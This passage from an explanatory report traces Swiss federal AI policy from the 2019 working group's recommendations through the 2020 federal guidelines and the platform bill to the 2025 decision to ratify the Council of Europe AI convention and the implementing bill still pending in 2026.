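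The report raises many questions about security policy, including whether AI could make it harder to stop a conflict from escalating and how weapons that select and attack targets without further human action would change warfare. It gives no new mandate in this field. The four action fields contain twelve tasks, all of which the group assigned to existing bodies. Switzerland already had a national strategy against cyber risks, another for critical infrastructure, and a partly confidential action plan for cyberdefence.

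One of the twelve tasks was to study whether Switzerland needed a national facility for testing AI. Like the study of a competence network, it involved several departments and might lead to a new institution. Yet the group classed the testing study as work within existing powers and the network as an additional need, so the distinction between the two categories was partly a matter of judgement.

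### The four new mandates

The remaining gap concerned international law. The group saw no additional need for action on Switzerland's general legal framework, but rules were emerging in many places abroad. In its paper on international bodies, SBFI describes principles that Google and Microsoft had written for themselves, standards from engineering associations and a non-binding recommendation that the OECD countries adopted in May 2019. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was considering a binding instrument. In November 2018 a draft resolution on AI failed at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, because governments disagreed about the agency's role. Some wanted it to do more, while others, including the United States and Britain, wanted it to keep to technical questions.

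A small country has limited influence on such processes but may have to live with the results. The working group also thought that rule-making by powerful technology companies lacked democratic legitimacy. It wanted to know when such principles become international law, and what Switzerland could do to shape them.

With strategic guidelines for federal AI policy, this made four new matters:

| Matter | Lead | Task | Deadline |
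|---|---|---|---|
| International law | Department of Foreign Affairs | Report on how international AI rules arise, what legal status they have and how far they create international law; if necessary, propose a Swiss position | End of 2020 |
| Media and public opinion | OFCOM, with the Federal Chancellery | Submit a governance report that examines measures on intermediaries and, where appropriate, proposes them | Spring 2021 |
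| AI in the administration | Federal IT Steering Unit, with the Federal Statistical Office | Examine the benefits and feasibility of an advisory contact point or competence network, also considering technologies such as blockchain | None given |
| Strategic guidelines | SERI, with OFCOM | Draw up guidelines based on the report and submit them to the Federal Council | Spring 2020 |

The group also recommended that OFCOM treat AI policy as an essential part of the "Digital Switzerland" strategy. Three of the four mandates called for further analysis and the fourth for guidelines. None required anyone to draft a law, which was consistent with the group's view that the existing legal framework was broadly adequate.

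### The dispute over a national AI strategy

By 2019 several groups outside the administration wanted a national AI strategy. Curioni, Czornomaz and colleagues argued in *Recommendations for an AI Strategy in Switzerland* that the country could lead in selected fields only if its research and development had a common direction. The contributors, from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and other institutions, wrote the white paper through a SATW platform while the working group was still preparing its report. They proposed action on data, the verification of AI systems, public trust, higher education, and small and medium-sized companies.

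Curioni and colleagues proposed a body that would set ethical and safety requirements for AI systems and a process for verifying them. They also wanted people to have a right to a digital copy of their personal data, which they could share through cooperatives they owned and controlled. EU citizens already had the right to a copy, but the Federal Council had left it out of its data protection bill because it feared it would make smaller companies less competitive.

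The think tank foraus and swissnex San Francisco, an office that promotes Swiss science and innovation abroad, invited the public to contribute ideas for a strategy. On their project page on Policy Kitchen, a platform for developing policy proposals, they noted that more than 20 countries had published or announced national AI strategies within two years. Switzerland had announced little more than a working group. The two organisations presented the resulting paper in Geneva on 24 October 2019 to 80 people from the government, international organisations, universities and civil society.

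The working group drew a different lesson from the foreign strategies. It noted in the SBFI report that they differed greatly. China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was spending heavily on research, while Finland concentrated on applications and cooperation. Switzerland has no single innovation strategy for any technology. Universities, companies and funding agencies largely set their own priorities, which the group believed let them respond to new opportunities in ways that suited them. The group also argued that AI was hard to separate from robotics, sensors and other digital technologies. The experts on science added that a separate funding programme for AI would be difficult to focus because so many disciplines used AI.

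Guidelines within "Digital Switzerland" were thus a compromise that would give federal offices a common direction without prescribing what universities or companies should develop. The Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology, in its summary of the Federal Council's decision, described the fourth matter as integrating AI policy into the overall digital strategy.

The compromise met the demand for coordination better than the demand for priorities. The group's standard entry for an action field has no line for cost or completion date, and the group did not rank the 37 tasks. It would therefore be hard to tell whether an office that promised to "follow developments" had done enough. A national strategy could have set targets and budgets, although strategies do not always include them.

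The group's survey also gave the critics some support. In its text on the administration, the group warned that other countries were already well ahead in planning and using AI, and that the gap would widen unless Switzerland addressed the matter intensively and in a coordinated way. This supports coordination within government, which guidelines can provide, but it does not show that the state should also choose research priorities. The high citation impact of Swiss papers suggests that researchers had done well without such direction. Proposals such as a verification body were a stronger argument for a strategy, because no university or company could establish one with public authority on its own. The group planned to study a testing facility only as part of security policy, and left the right to a copy of one's data to a separate review that the Federal Council had already ordered.

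## What the government did with the recommendations

The working group asked for strategic guidelines and three studies, on international law, online platforms and AI expertise in the administration. The Federal Council adopted the guidelines within a year. The studies took longer, and the one on platforms has led to a bill. In 2023 the Federal Council also reconsidered whether existing Swiss law could deal with AI.

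### The 2020 guidelines

The working group drafted the guidelines under SERI's leadership. They were due in spring 2020, but the Federal Council adopted them only in November. The final text refers to the revised Data Protection Act and a new "Digital Switzerland" strategy, both from September, and to a digital foreign policy strategy from November. This may explain part of the delay.

The Federal Council's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for the Confederation* are intended for federal agencies and outside bodies that carry out public tasks. They apply when an agency develops an AI strategy for its sector, writes or amends rules for a sector that AI affects, develops or uses AI systems itself, or helps shape international rules.

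Three of the seven guidelines concern policy. Guideline 2 commits the Confederation to providing good conditions for business and research, keeping rules technology-neutral, and letting companies and scientists choose which technologies to use. Guideline 6 is that Switzerland should help shape global AI rules in bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and follow developments in the EU and NATO. Guideline 7 calls for including companies, civil society and experts from around the world in these debates, and for strengthening Geneva as a centre of digital governance. These three guidelines largely continue positions from the 2019 report, and it would be hard to check whether an agency had followed them.

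The other four guidelines concern AI systems and the people they affect. Guideline 1, "Putting people first", is the most concrete. If an application is likely to affect fundamental rights, the agency should carry out an impact assessment, monitor the system continuously and provide safeguards. It should use well-balanced, high-quality data or compensate for the lack of it. The Data Protection Act also requires impact assessments, but only for processing personal data, whereas the guideline covers any effect on fundamental rights.

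Guideline 3 covers transparency. People should be able to tell when AI is involved in a decision and when they are interacting with an AI system. Anyone affected by a decision, directly or indirectly, should be able to trace how it was made, and experts should be able to verify how the system works. Agencies should disclose the system's purpose and, within their legal obligations, the data used to train it.

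Guideline 3 again goes further than the statutory duty to inform, which covers only fully automated decisions. It means that people in a project like the asylum trial should be able to recognise that AI helped choose their canton, even if an official made the final choice.

The Federal Council added that traceability is a fundamental challenge for some AI methods and that agencies must take this into account. It did not explain whether an agency should avoid such a method, restrict it to minor decisions or use it with extra checks, which leaves a large gap in the guideline.

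Under Guideline 4, on accountability, liability must be clearly defined and it must not be possible to delegate responsibility to machines. An agency therefore cannot defend a wrongful decision by blaming its software. The guideline does not specify how to divide responsibility among the official, the agency and the supplier.

Guideline 5 requires systems to be safe, robust and resilient, and not vulnerable to misuse. The last condition makes more sense as a requirement for proportionate safeguards, which also appear in the guideline. Many image classifiers and language models can still be manipulated, so a literal reading would exclude them.

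Most of these concerns come from the SBFI report, which discusses opacity, biased data and responsibility for autonomous machines. The Federal Council also drew on principles from the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU. An annex on education and research adds a preference for open AI systems wherever possible. It also repeats that the Confederation does not prescribe technologies, so the preference qualifies its usual neutrality only slightly.

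### Legal force and use

The guidelines are a "general frame of reference". The Federal Council wrote that agencies must observe them, but that how far they apply depends on the context. They contain no sanctions, assign no office to approve projects and create no new right of complaint.

A second annex lists the statutes that contain the binding rules. For instance, a federal agency needs a basis in an act of parliament if its data processing could seriously interfere with a person's fundamental rights, as an automated decision might. The annex also shows that existing law can apply to a product without covering all its risks. The toy ordinance protects children's health but does not address the dangers of connecting a toy to the internet, and the Data Protection Act covers only the risks to data and privacy.

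The Federal Council asked OFCOM (BAKOM in German) to evaluate the guidelines every two years, and OFCOM surveyed the administration in 2022 and in spring 2024. *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz*, OFCOM's 2025 regulatory review, reports the 2024 results. The guidelines were well known, and officials consulted them in practice and found them understandable. But slightly more than a third of respondents wanted changes, mainly more concrete wording. OFCOM concluded that the guidelines had rather limited influence on project design because they were so general, and that officials needed practical instructions.

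In the surveys, officials reported their own use of the guidelines, so the results cannot show whether people affected by a system received an explanation or whether agencies carried out the impact assessments.

Groups outside the government also demanded clearer rules. BAKOM cites a 2024 appeal published by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making. AlgorithmWatch warned that AI can discriminate, and a broad coalition called on the Federal Council to act.

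### International rules and online platforms

The Department of Foreign Affairs delivered its report on international AI rules in April 2022, more than a year after the deadline. Switzerland later chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe AI convention, in which 57 countries took part, including all the G7 states. It argued there for harmonising the international legal framework, so the working group's wish for Switzerland to influence such rules was at least partly fulfilled.

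A bill also followed OFCOM's report on intermediaries, which was due in spring 2021 and appeared that November. In April 2023 the Federal Council announced that it wanted to regulate large platforms. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023), a news article updated after the public consultation, the planned law would strengthen users' rights and require services such as Google, Facebook and TikTok to be fairer and more transparent. After the consultation the Federal Council expanded the measures to protect young people and added AI platforms to the bill.

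One aim of the bill is to limit the harmful effects of recommendation algorithms, intended or not. This was the project group's main concern in 2019. In October 2026, as the bill was moving to its next stage, *Plattformregulierung* (2026), a comment in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, called for stricter rules than the Federal Council had proposed.

### Expertise and coordination in the administration

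The study of a contact point for AI led to the Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence (CNAI), which the Federal Statistical Office set up on the government's instructions. Since 2022, the network has helped people inside and outside the administration exchange knowledge and find partners for AI projects. This matches the advisory role the working group had suggested.

The number of AI projects has grown much faster than the arrangements for coordinating them. The working group knew of seven in March 2019. Six years later, the federal auditors counted more than 100 that had been started (Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle, *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, 2025). They credited the 2019 report with prompting the administration's institutional framework on AI, which they considered a solid foundation. However, the offices had mostly developed projects on their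 own initiative, with hardly any connection to the framework. The auditors warned that this could lead to duplicate systems and unauthorised software that would be hard to bring under control later. They also found very few projects that used AI to prepare or make decisions.

The Federal Council ordered a coordination plan and a strategy for the administration's own use of AI in September 2024, according to its *Confederation wishes to strengthen coordination of artificial intelligence in the administration* (2024). Under the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei)'s *Konzept zur Weiterentwicklung der Koordination für den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*, the CNAI contact point belongs to the Chancellery's digital transformation unit, and specialist offices contribute their expertise. The Chancellery's *Umsetzungsplan zur KI-Strategie der Bundesverwaltung*, the plan for carrying out the strategy,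 makes the CNAI network responsible for several measures.

In September 2026 the administration dropped two of the strategy's measures because only two million francs were available, according to a related-news note in Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026).

The Federal Council nevertheless wants to use AI more widely. Inside IT's *Bund beschleunigt Verwaltungsprozesse mit KI* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Council had adopted guidelines for automating administrative processes. Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026) lists consultations between offices, the examination of cases and back-office work among the processes that could be automated. Examining cases is the most sensitive of these, because software that prepares a case can influence the outcome even if, as the working group wanted, an official makes the final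 decision.

### The new review of AI regulation

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council asked OFCOM and the Department of Foreign Affairs to identify approaches to regulating AI that would build on Swiss law and be compatible with both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. About 25 federal offices took part in the new review. It was narrower than the 2019 report because it dealt with federal law and left out subjects such as education and security.

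OFCOM asked 66 federal bodies about current and planned rules in their fields, and 41 replied. According to OFCOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), 80 percent of respondents thought that regulating each sector separately was not enough. They feared contradictory rules and delays, and thought a common approach would make better use of scarce expertise. In the review itself, OFCOM was more cautious, writing that a majority found the purely sectoral approach insufficient and that 80 percent considered a general approach at least "not far-fetched".

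Eighty percent of the replies means about 33 bodies, or half of those asked. The bodies most interested in AI may also have been the most likely to reply. The result is still striking because the 2019 approach had relied on each office to solve the problems in its own field. Some were already doing so, such as the federal police, who had written rules on responsible AI into the contract for a new fingerprint system. But several offices now faced the same questions about transparency, data and discrimination.

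The review broadly confirmed the 2019 report's conclusions on criminal law and most questions of civil liability. For example, existing strict liability rules for road traffic and aviation would cover self-driving cars and drones. However, the review found that the Product Liability Act needed modernising. Lawyers disagreed about whether training an AI system on protected works falls under copyright law. OFCOM expected a need for regulation either way, because developers need a lawful way to train their systems if copyright applies, and authors may need other protection if it does not.

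The Federal Office of Justice wrote the legal analysis for the review. In the version published by BAKOM, the office concluded that Swiss law applies fully to AI but would need changes if Switzerland ratified the convention, and more generally to meet the challenges of AI.

### What the convention would change

The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. It requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. Its provisions apply directly to public bodies. For private companies, each state must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it intends to do so. The convention exempts defence and most research and development, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security.

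BAKOM grouped the treaty's obligations by how well Swiss law already met them. The law seemed sufficient on the integrity of democratic processes and on public consultation. It did not go far enough on transparency, safe innovation, legal remedies and procedural guarantees. It had no general rules on assessing the risks and effects of AI systems or on effective supervision of compliance with the treaty.

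OFCOM outlined three approaches. The Federal Council could continue with separate rules for each sector, ratify the convention, or ratify it and also regulate AI systems as products on the model of the EU's AI Act. For the second approach it described a minimal and a more extensive version:

| Matter | Minimal version | More extensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | AI systems used by the state | Possibly private systems too |
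| Risk and impact assessment | Public bodies and a limited group of private ones | More private bodies, greater detail, possibly official confirmation |
| Discrimination | Further measures possible, without extending fundamental rights guarantees | Possibly stronger protection between private parties |
| Supervision | Existing authorities, with powers to investigate but not to impose sanctions | Possibly powers to decide and impose sanctions |
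| Coordination | An existing office or a network | Possibly a new office |

The third approach, copying the AI Act, could help Swiss manufacturers avoid additional assessments by an EU body for high-risk products containing AI. Switzerland and the EU have an agreement to accept each other's safety assessments for many industrial products, but the AI Act affects 12 of the 20 product sectors named in it. The agreement would need an update to prevent the additional assessments. Even if Switzerland copied the Act, the EU would have to agree to that update, which OFCOM thought possible in 2028 at the earliest. OFCOM also had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market and received very few replies when it asked businesses about the AI Act's effects.

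### The 2025 decision and the delayed bill

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the convention and rejected a general law on the EU model. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, the Department of Justice and Police was to prepare a bill for public consultation by the end of 2026. The bill would cover in particular transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. OFCOM was to plan non-binding measures, such as industry agreements and voluntary commitments, by the same date.

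The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* because the government would continue to regulate by sector and would limit general rules to a few areas that affect fundamental rights.

Albert Rösti, the head of the department responsible for communications, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to the Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026). Parliament must approve the treaty before it can bind Switzerland, and citizens can then demand a popular vote. In October 2025 the Federal Office of Justice invited participants to a working day on how to implement the convention, for which it prepared *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025).

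The bill has since fallen behind schedule. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim report on the work, and Swiss IT Magazine reported that the consultation would begin in spring 2027. In early December 2026 there was still no consultation draft showing which private companies the new duties would cover or what powers the supervisors would have.

OFCOM was further along with its part of the work. In October it published an overview of measures in the various sectors and a guide to help associations and companies write their own AI codes. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) described the plan as having two levels, with guidelines and voluntary commitments supplementing binding law.

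### Continuity and change since 2019

The government has kept most of the working group's approach. It still rejects a comprehensive AI act, prefers changes to sector-specific laws and leaves room for self-regulation. The review repeated the group's regulatory principles with few changes, including technology neutrality and limited state intervention in the market. BAKOM also accepted the 2019 conclusion as a description of the situation at the time.

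The Federal Council now wants some binding rules on AI that apply across sectors, which is the clearest departure from its 2019 approach. At that time, each office dealt with its own field, and coordinating and exchanging knowledge was considered enough. OFCOM has since concluded that self-regulation by private companies would not be enough to meet the convention's obligations.

The review also defined AI, which the working group had avoided doing. Following the convention, it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from explicit or implicit goals how to produce results, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Agencies and companies need a definition to know which systems a duty to register or assess AI would cover.

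How far the government moves away from technology neutrality will depend on the draft. OFCOM suggested, for example, that the duty to inform people about automated decisions also cover partly automated ones. Such a rule could apply to any software, including a simple formula, while a register of AI systems would single out one technology.

The treatment of discrimination will matter more to the people affected. A minimal version would cover private companies only where fundamental rights already have some effect between private parties, or where the law is to recognise such an effect in future. It might therefore not help someone who pays reliably but is refused credit because they live in a bad neighbourhood, an example the working group gave in 2019. The more extensive version could help, but it would place new duties on private lenders.
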